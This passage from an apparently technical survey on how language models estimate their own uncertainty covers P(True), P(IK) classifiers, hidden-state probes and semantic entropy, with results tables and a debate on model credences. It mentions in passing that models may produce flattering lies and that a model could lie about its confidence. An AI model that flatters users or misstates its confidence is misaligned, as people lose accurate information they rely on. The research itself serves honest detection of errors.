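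Among later models, the larger ones are not always better at judging their own answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured a version of P(True) on MMLU, using "yes" in place of "True". Qwen3-32B reached an AUROC of 0.861, but the larger Llama 3 70B reached only 0.584. Llama's calibration error was 0.200, close to its share of wrong answers on MMLU, which is what we would expect if it assigned "yes" a probability near 1 for almost every answer. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral-3-3B, but the smaller model was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones on two of the tests.

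Post-training may explain part of the difference, since the 2022 results came from base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models under three ways of asking for confidence. The quality of P(True) therefore has to be checked for each model and task, although it reached high AUROCs in some recent models.

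### A classifier that reads the question

P(IK) doesn't need a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added a classification head, a small extra output layer, to the model. The head reads the hidden state, the long list of numbers that the network computes at each token, at the last token of the question. In its simplest form, a head computes

$$P(\text{IK}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

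To create the training labels, the researchers sampled 30 of the model's own answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Training used the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, so the classifier minimizes its penalty on that question by giving "I know" a probability of 2/3, the share of right answers.

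The head produces its score before there is an answer, so the score cannot be an average of the answer's token probabilities. Its training target can also be the opposite of what those probabilities suggest. Suppose a model says in all 30 samples that the capital of Australia is Sydney, with a probability of 0.99 each time. The average probability is 0.99, but the target is the share of right answers, which is zero, so training pushes P(IK) towards zero. The head learns to predict correctness, but it may use signs of uncertainty about the next word if they help, since it reads the state from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

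*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the two sources differ. It compared 19 kinds of input for classifiers that predict correctness, and found that adding output probabilities to hidden states reliably improved the ranking. Evidently, a simple classifier can't recover all the information in the probabilities from the hidden states alone.

A model can also be right without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. If a question asks for a composite number between 1 and 100, a random guess is right about three times in four. The correct P(IK) would then be about 0.75 even for a model that does not know what a composite number is.

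#### From trivia to arithmetic and code

The researchers trained P(IK) on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, adjusting the whole model along with the head. They then tested it on other tasks. A further version learned from four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. Neither version saw GSM8K, the set of word problems, in training. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

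| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

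On trivia, P(IK) was very well calibrated. Some of its ability to rank questions carried over to every other task, and larger models generally transferred better, but calibration often did not carry over. On arithmetic, the classifier trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, yet its Brier score was more than four times that of the classifier whose training data included arithmetic. On missing words, its scores were uniformly too low, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would give.

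Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, which neither version had seen. But the scores went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so they were still miscalibrated.

P(IK) also changed appropriately when the prompt contained relevant information, though its training data contained only bare questions. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On word problems, correct hints raised the score more than incorrect ones did, and hints from other problems lowered it. Memorising which questions were easy or hard could not explain these changes.

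### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A P(IK) classifier could work well by detecting questions that are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained classifiers on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly.

| Trivia questions | Mean score from A's classifier | Mean score from B's classifier |
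|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher average score on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Models trained from A and from B predicted A's knowledge equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's knowledge, the model trained from B did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Most of what P(IK) measures is therefore not specific to the model, although some of it is.

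Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with much larger models and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own success. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success on MMLU questions with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. These figures are a weak test, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. When the predictors were also given Llama's answers, Qwen predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly, and they found similar patterns in other model families.

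*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models it tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. When two models both answer a question correctly, a classifier can correctly predict one model's success from the other's hidden state.

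Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on all questions but tested them only where the models' results differed. On factual questions, a classifier trained on the model's own hidden states beat one trained on another model's in all nine comparisons, by around 5%. There was no advantage in mathematics. The factual result agrees well with the small difference Kadavath and colleagues found. A plausible explanation is that models differ in which facts they have memorised, and the hidden state partly reflects whether the model has retrieved one.

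It may not matter which model's hidden states the classifier reads if the goal is only to tell whether an answer is right. The choice of model matters more for the thesis about epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the knowledge a particular model lacks.

### Has generalisation improved?

Later researchers usually leave the language model unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier, on its hidden states. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a close counterpart to P(IK) this way in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions a model answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They score a new question by its position along that direction.

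They learned the direction from TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their AUROCs can be set beside the 2022 results, with the caution that the models and arithmetic questions differ and that Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the whole model:

| Test questions | P(IK), 2022 | Question-only probes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.78–0.86 |
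| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.50–0.60 |

The probes transferred fairly well to other factual questions. AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for questions about which country a city is in, and from 0.68 to 0.83 for questions about a notable person's birth year. On GSM8K, the probes performed close to chance, no matter how many trivia questions the researchers trained them on.

Good results on familiar questions can be misleading. On TriviaQA, a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and nothing from inside the model, beat the probe for five of the six models, but it did much worse than the probe on most of the other factual sets. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) is about predictors that use features of the question instead of what the model knows.

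Hidden states can contain information about success in mathematics, despite the failure on GSM8K. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics problems and reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.88 for code, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. A probe evidently needs training on the kind of problem it will be used for.

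Correct answers are harder to predict from the question for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76.

A probe can instead read the hidden state after the reasoning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on other sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's calibration error was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on EntityQuestions, where the model answered only 26.7% of questions correctly. The probe's AUROC there was 0.913. This is the best evidence here that calibration can carry over to a different set of questions, at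 least when both sets are factual.

On SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, the model was right 6.6% of the time, so a constant score of zero would have had an error of 0.066, lower than the probe's 0.075. On mathematics the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched accuracy. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that probes were well calibrated on new reasoning problems when they had been trained on problems of that kind.

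Xi and colleagues' probe was also much better at recognising which questions a model can answer than at choosing among its answers to the same question, where its AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for a Ministral model. Picking the highest-scoring answer was barely more useful than taking a majority vote.

Transfer remains a problem in broader comparisons. Srey and colleagues tested probes on seven question sets and found that performance dropped clearly on new sets, especially when the format also changed, for example from open questions to multiple choice. Compressed summaries of the model's internal signals held up better than raw hidden states, and more complex probes generally transferred worse. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) likewise found that probes that used only hidden states from a single task did poorly on other tasks.

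Training on varied data is still the most successful remedy, as it was in 2022. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets, though probes trained on each of those datasets worked well there. The information was present but lay in a different direction, and the paper proposes training on several datasets together. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the same remedy worked for the related task of detecting false statements. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth failed to detect lies that flatter the user, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each.

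Xiao and colleagues trained a whole language model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' right and wrong answers. After training on MMLU alone, it ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as a model trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896. Its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 0.031. As with P(IK) on arithmetic, the ranking transferred much better than the probabilities.

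Generalisation has therefore improved in places, chiefly between sets of factual questions, but nobody has shown a probe that stays calibrated across all the questions users might ask. The need for labels has become less of an obstacle, since Srey and colleagues got useful results from 128 to 256 labelled examples, and Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 160. Access remains a barrier because probes need hidden states, which commercial services don't normally provide. Xi and colleagues partly avoid this by training a model to write out the probe's score as its stated confidence. The company that has the model must still do the training, but users then need only the text.

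#### Confident errors inside the model

A head can lower its score for a confident error only if the model's hidden state differs from the one that produces a correct answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the two states often don't differ. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It might also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because it has learned a strong and real association between Obama and Chicago.

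To separate errors of association from other errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers, and measured how much the output changed. They classed an error as one of association if the output changed more than it did on average for right answers. For Llama 3 8B, detectors of wrong answers had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of association.

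The truth argument also applies to hidden states. A probe can detect that a model has recalled something about Obama without detecting that it is wrong. Errors of association made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but 29% of its errors on the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, which are probably the ones people ask about most. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of those without a strong association but only 33% of those with one.

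## Uncertainty over meanings and uncertainty about facts

Probes need a model's hidden states, and most also need answers labeled right or wrong. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues built on the idea of adding up the probabilities of paraphrases, measures how much a model's answers to a single question vary in meaning. It needs neither hidden states nor labeled answers.

### Sampling, sorting and adding up

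A program asks the model the same question several times, typically ten, and draws each answer by random sampling. It then sorts the answers into clusters, with one meaning per cluster. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second, smaller language model makes that judgement. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if it finds no match. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each cluster and takes the entropy over the clusters:

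$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked ten times who wrote *The Origin of Species* and names Darwin seven times, Wallace twice and Thomas Huxley once. If each cluster's probability is its share of the replies (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the three −p ln p terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the semantic entropy is their sum, 0.80. The entropy would be zero if all ten replies named the same author, and 2.30, the maximum for ten replies, if each named a different one.

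Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the judge was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a given passage.

Their original formula for the last step also wrongly averaged −ln *p* over the clusters, giving a meaning that came up once as much weight as one that came up seven times. For the ten replies about Darwin, that gives 1.42 instead of 0.80. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, point out that a plain average would be right only if the program could sample meanings directly, but it samples strings. Weighting each cluster by its probability, as in the formula above, also worked better in their experiments.

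### Why counting replies is enough

The probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 can come straight from the counts. At a temperature of 1, a model produces each string with its sequence probability, so the chance that a reply lands in cluster $c$ is

$$\Pr(\text{reply} \in c) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x) = p(c \mid x)$$

Each reply has probability $p(c \mid x)$ of falling in the cluster, so the share of replies that do is an unbiased estimate of the cluster's summed sequence probability. A program with access only to the text therefore estimates the same distribution over meanings as one with access to every token probability.

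In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the counting version discrete semantic entropy. They used it for GPT-4, which did not return its probabilities at the time.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With ten replies, a share of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.14. The estimated entropy also tends to be too low, partly because a meaning with a probability of 0.1 is absent from all ten replies about 35% of the time. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80, but estimates from ten replies average about 0.69.

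Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for meanings that ordinary sampling misses. Their program takes one answer and finds the tokens that matter most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes nothing important, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" does. The program makes replacements that change the meaning, as long as the model gives them a reasonable probability, and lets the model finish the sentence. This search produces rare meanings more often than the model would, so each answer is weighted by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the search. An answer that the model would give 5% of the time and the search gives 50% of the time counts as a tenth of an answer. On several sets of questions, the resulting entropy predicted errors better than entropy from ordinary sampling.

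Counts match summed probabilities only under plain sampling, but Farquhar and colleagues restricted which tokens could be sampled. At each step they kept at most the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only the smallest set with a total probability of at least 0.9. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 as the first token, every reply starts with "Paris", and the estimate leaves out the other 8%.

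Farquhar and colleagues' version with token probabilities departs from the model's distribution in another way, because it uses length-normalised probabilities. In the earlier invented example, "Charles Darwin" had a sequence probability of 0.684 and "Alfred Russel Wallace" had 0.02. If each string came up once, rescaling these to add up to 1 would give Darwin 0.97. Rescaling the length-normalised figures of 0.88 and 0.38 would give him only 0.70, and the entropy would rise from 0.13 to 0.61. The version that counts replies avoids this distortion, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions predicted errors about equally well.

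### Thirty combinations of task and model

The main experiments used six open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. The models answered in single sentences without seeing any source text. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to compute the entropy. They graded a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1 to approximate the model's best attempt.

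Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. P(True), with up to 20 marked examples in the prompt, had 0.698. Entropy over strings, using length-normalised probabilities, had 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness had 0.687. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training questions, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

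The paraphrase argument predicts semantic entropy's lead over string entropy, though some of that lead may instead arise because length normalisation works poorly on full sentences. The baselines did not include the plain sequence probability of the most likely answer, which slightly outperformed semantic entropy in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. Grouping answers by meaning clearly makes entropy a better measure of uncertainty, but the probability of a single well-chosen string may provide much of the same information.

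Strict two-way entailment can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B Chat sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Since the year does not entail the full date, the program put the answers into separate clusters and flagged the model as uncertain. String entropy classified this case correctly. A looser test would merge the two dates, but it might also merge answers whose difference matters.

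Longer texts need an extra step, because two paragraphs rarely have the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. The entropy, averaged over each claim's questions, identified false claims better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

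The paper targets confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed could have changed them. It excludes errors that a model makes consistently. The term's meaning varies between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it in almost the opposite way, for a wrong answer that the model gives to every rewording of a question. It uses "semantic illusion" for an error that at least one rewording corrects.

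### Successors

Many researchers have since changed parts of the method. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists variants such as Kernel Language Entropy, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy and Semantic Structural Entropy.

Critics often object to the sharp boundaries between clusters. Suppose the judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, the program compares C only with A and makes two clusters, giving an entropy of 0.64. If B arrives first, both others match it, so the entropy is zero.

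Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups. They score every pair of answers for similarity, combining an entailment judgement with the distance between numerical summaries of the two sentences. They measure how much the answers disagree by computing an entropy from the resulting network. In tests on four open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of short questions, the method had the best or second-best AUROC in most combinations of model and question set, ahead of both versions of semantic entropy. Assigning each answer to a single group made the method worse on every question set.

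Their other tests are relevant to sampling methods in general. Accuracy fell sharply with three samples, levelled off at around ten, and barely improved with fifty. Sentence similarity without entailment did worst, because similar sentences can contradict each other, as "It was Darwin" and "It was Wallace" do. All of these tests used fairly small models, so they don't show how much the refinements help with the strongest current models.

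#### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

Sampling ten extra answers to measure semantic entropy makes a reply take several times as much computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, therefore trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden state whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. They derived the training labels from ten sampled answers per question, so they didn't need to know the correct answers.

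The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did almost as well when given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. One of the highest results, on the life-science questions, is less impressive than it looks because many of those questions call for yes or no. This limits the number of possible meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising that type of question.

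These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar question sets, their average AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world, so a probe for correctness may learn which topics a model does well on. That would help explain why P(IK)-style classifiers transfer so poorly. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers and measuring the entropy directly. They must also miss the same errors as direct measurement, because a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would give a low score to any error that the model repeats every time.

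### Equal entropy, unequal knowledge

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about which meaning the model will express. This amounts to epistemic uncertainty for some questions but not for others, as these invented cases show.

| Semantic entropy | Nothing left to know | Something left to know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every reply gives Paris as the capital of France | Every reply repeats the same misconception |
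| 0.69 | Half the replies predict heads for a fair coin, half tails | Half the replies give Canberra as the capital of Australia, half Sydney |
| 2.08 | Asked for any planet of the Solar System, the model names all eight equally often | Asked for a stranger's date of birth, the model gives eight invented dates equally often |

Each row contains two identical distributions, so no function of the cluster probabilities can distinguish the left-hand case from the right-hand one. String probabilities had the same problem with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Rome", but reading the answers was enough to solve it. Distinguishing the cases here also requires knowing what kind of question the model was answering.

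The method suits cases like the invented date of birth, where the question has one right answer, the model has not learned it, and its replies vary. When asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model in Farquhar and colleagues' examples sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 70B Chat described a different function each time.

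#### Errors that every sample repeats

The method cannot detect a misconception that the model repeats in every reply. If all ten replies give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the entropy is zero even though the answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee factual answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* measured semantic entropy on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. With five samples per question, the average was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on TruthfulQA's own answers. The sampling settings may have made semantic entropy perform a little worse, since a temperature of 0.7 and the removal of unlikely tokens both reduce variety. But the averages are so low that, for most of the wrong answers, the samples must have agreed almost completely in meaning.

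A model can repeat an error that does not come from a false belief in the training text. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports errors that models make with high certainty on questions they can otherwise answer correctly. With a Mistral model, more of these errors counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely answer but does not change whether that answer is correct, so a temperature of 1 is safer for detecting errors.

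#### Coins and lists

For a fair coin, an entropy of 0.69 is correct because it equals ln 2, the entropy of the toss itself, which further knowledge would not reduce. Real models seldom produce this value. The GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek models that answered "heads" to every coin request had an entropy of about zero. Neither value measures what a model doesn't know. It helps to ask for the chance of heads instead. A model that knows the odds will answer "50%" every time, and an entropy of zero then correctly reflects that it has nothing more to learn about them.

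When a model is asked to name a planet, semantic entropy can be high with no risk of error, because all eight possible answers are right. A system that withheld high-entropy answers would still refuse to name one. Asking for the planet nearest the Sun would remove the problem, and so would judging each answer separately with P(True). Semantic entropy therefore works best as a warning for questions with a single settled answer, which make up most of the test sets.

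### In what sense the entropy is aleatoric

Aichberger and colleagues call semantic entropy aleatoric, as they do the sequence probability, and they derive this from a formula. Let $p_w$ be the distribution over meanings of the model with parameters $w$, and let $\tilde w$ range over the parameters of other models that the same training data could have produced, weighted by how well the data support them. Then

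$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\text{CE}(p_w, p_{\tilde w})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p_w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\text{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde w})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is the average logarithmic penalty when outcomes come from one distribution and predictions from another. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The middle term, $H(p_w)$, is the semantic entropy. It depends on only one set of parameters, so it cannot show whether other models that fit the data equally well would have answered differently.

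Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 and "Canberra" 0.01, so that its semantic entropy is 0.06. Suppose also that the training data equally support two kinds of model, half with these same probabilities and half with the two reversed. The divergence is zero from the first kind and 4.50 from the second, for an average of 2.25. The model almost always gives the same answer, even though its training data support both answers equally. Its entropy alone therefore leaves out nearly all of the total uncertainty.

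The epistemic term would catch this error if anyone could measure it, but training several large models to compare is often too expensive, as Kuhn and colleagues note. It would also miss some misconceptions, because disagreement between models shows what the training data leave undecided, not whether the data are true. If the training text consistently says that Sydney is the capital, all the models that fit it will agree, and the epistemic term will be zero as well.

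*Semantic Energy* (2025) goes further and argues that semantic entropy fails to capture epistemic uncertainty because a model's probabilities only compare its possible responses with one another. Their entropy would represent real uncertainty only if the training data matched the real world perfectly and the model matched the training data exactly.

This claim is right about repeated errors but too strong in general, partly because "aleatoric" has two meanings here. In the decomposition, it covers any randomness that remains once the parameters are fixed, while in the ordinary sense it covers only randomness in the outcome. The capital of Australia is not random, but when a model splits its replies between Canberra and Sydney, the split counts as aleatoric under the decomposition, even though it may well exist because the model never learned the answer.

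An experiment by Kossen and colleagues supports this reading. They gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions with and without a passage from which it could infer the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Most of the entropy therefore seems to have been epistemic, since added information removed it. A passage about a fair coin could not reduce uncertainty about the next toss in this way. The test is imperfect because a passage can also narrow the answers to a question that has many right ones. For example, a passage that mentions only Saturn would narrow the answers to a request to name any planet. However, few trivia questions have many right answers.

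Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although they attribute the errors they detect to missing knowledge. Their AUROC of 0.790 makes this explanation plausible for questions with fixed answers. Semantic entropy rises with some gaps in a model's knowledge but not others, and its value does not show which gaps it has missed.

### Whether there is a degree of belief to measure

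All of these measures can be useful without showing that a model believes anything. They only have to flag wrong answers more often than right ones. But as Keeling and Street observe, many researchers hope to train honest systems, and honesty requires a model's reported confidence to match the confidence it has. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

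Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute 80% confidence to a model usually mean literally that it has a credence, the same kind of mental state that helps explain human behaviour, and are not using shorthand for a token probability. This doesn't settle whether models have credences. The best evidence would be an ability that credences explain better than anything else does. A model that can describe a space after moving through it by typed commands might have degrees of confidence about the layout, but it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

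Probes that distinguish true statements from false ones show that a model's hidden states carry information about truth. They don't show that the model has beliefs, because a probe would succeed equally well on desires that happened to correlate with the truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like.

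#### From repeated answers to a credence

The simplest way to infer a model's credence from samples is to measure how often they agree. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies about who directed *Fight Club*, the inferred credence that he did is about 0.95. Keeling and Street object that whoever runs the model can change that figure without changing the model, by altering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. They accept that sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1 would remove this distortion, because it reproduces the distribution that training produced. But they think we still lack a reason to expect the frequencies to reflect credences at all.

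The cases in the table suggest when there might be a reason to treat the share of replies giving an answer as the model's confidence in it. The quiz-site argument supplies a reason for questions with a single right answer and well-informed writers. It doesn't extend to the planets or the coin. A model that names Saturn in an eighth of its replies isn't necessarily 12.5% confident that Saturn is a planet, and one that always replies "heads" isn't necessarily certain that the coin will land that way. The misconception is different because full agreement on "Sydney" could accurately measure a false belief, just as a person who has always thought that Sydney is the capital of Australia is sincerely certain and wrong. Semantic entropy fails to detect the error in that case, but it may still measure confidence.

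#### From "yes" and "no" to a credence

Another approach is to ask a model about one claim at a time and use the token probabilities of its reply. Keeling and Street consider three rules for doing this, which they call bridge principles. For example, a model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" might assign a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.10 to other words of agreement, 0.10 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant tokens.

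| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Yes" alone | 0.60 |
| Additive | All words of agreement | 0.70 |
| Normalised | Agreement divided by agreement plus denial | 0.875 |

The simple rule leaves out other ways to agree. The additive rule lets irrelevant tokens lower the credence. The normalised rule excludes those tokens, but it also excludes "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim. Counting "probably" would mean combining the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do that. They add that rewording the question changes the probabilities, so any rule requires an arbitrary choice of wording.

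*Are language models rational?*, which appeared at about the same time, defends the rule that they reject. The rule defines a model's credence in a claim as the total probability of the sequences that agree with it, divided by the total for agreement and denial. It deliberately leaves out phrases such as "I am quite sure", because a model's choice of such a phrase ought to match its credence, and nobody could check the match if the phrase had helped to define the credence. This partly answers the objection about "probably", but not the objection about rewording. The definition also covers only what a model reveals when asked, so it would fail for a model that lies.

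Its definition also allows incoherent credences. For example, a model might agree with a claim at 0.8 and with its negation at 0.6. The paper treats this as a failure of rationality, using an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that an incoherent set of credences is always less accurate than some coherent one. The sum of squared errors for 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.40 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false. For the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, the sums are 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases.

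That criticism applies only to something that aims at truth, and *Are language models rational?* argues that a base model does not. Its internal states succeed if they help to predict text, even when they represent the world falsely, so they are not beliefs. Training that rewards truthful answers can turn such states into beliefs by giving them a new function. On this view, the models that have beliefs are the post-trained ones. Researchers often find these models' token probabilities overconfident, so having beliefs evidently does not guarantee well-calibrated token probabilities.

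#### Belief inferred from behaviour

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties belief to behaviour. He thinks the word "belief" fits a bare next-token predictor poorly and fits better as people build more sophisticated systems around one. If he is right, a system's degree of belief should be judged from its behaviour across many situations, not from any one probability.

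In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely the outcome was, and in the other thirteen they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

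They then assumed that all 16 of a model's responses to a case depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that a higher number made each positive decision more likely. They estimated the number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable.

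Some prompts described the same decision in different ways. A model should make the same choice whether it is told to act when the probability is above one in three, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at two to one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the prompt described a bet. In the strongest models, such effects largely disappeared, and the method's predictions carried over to kinds of decisions and subject areas that were not used to fit it.

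This is the best available reply to doubts about whether models have degrees of belief, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. It would not satisfy Keeling and Street, who want a state inside the model that causes its behaviour. It also doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate, because a model can act consistently on a false one. Because it concerns responses rather than token probabilities, it gives more support to the claim that there is something to measure than to any of the scores.

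Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's degree of belief can therefore depend on what it has just written. The token probabilities of a final answer reflect only the line of reasoning that led to it, but sampling whole responses and comparing their conclusions also covers other lines of reasoning the model might have followed.

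## When next-token training gives calibrated confidence in answers

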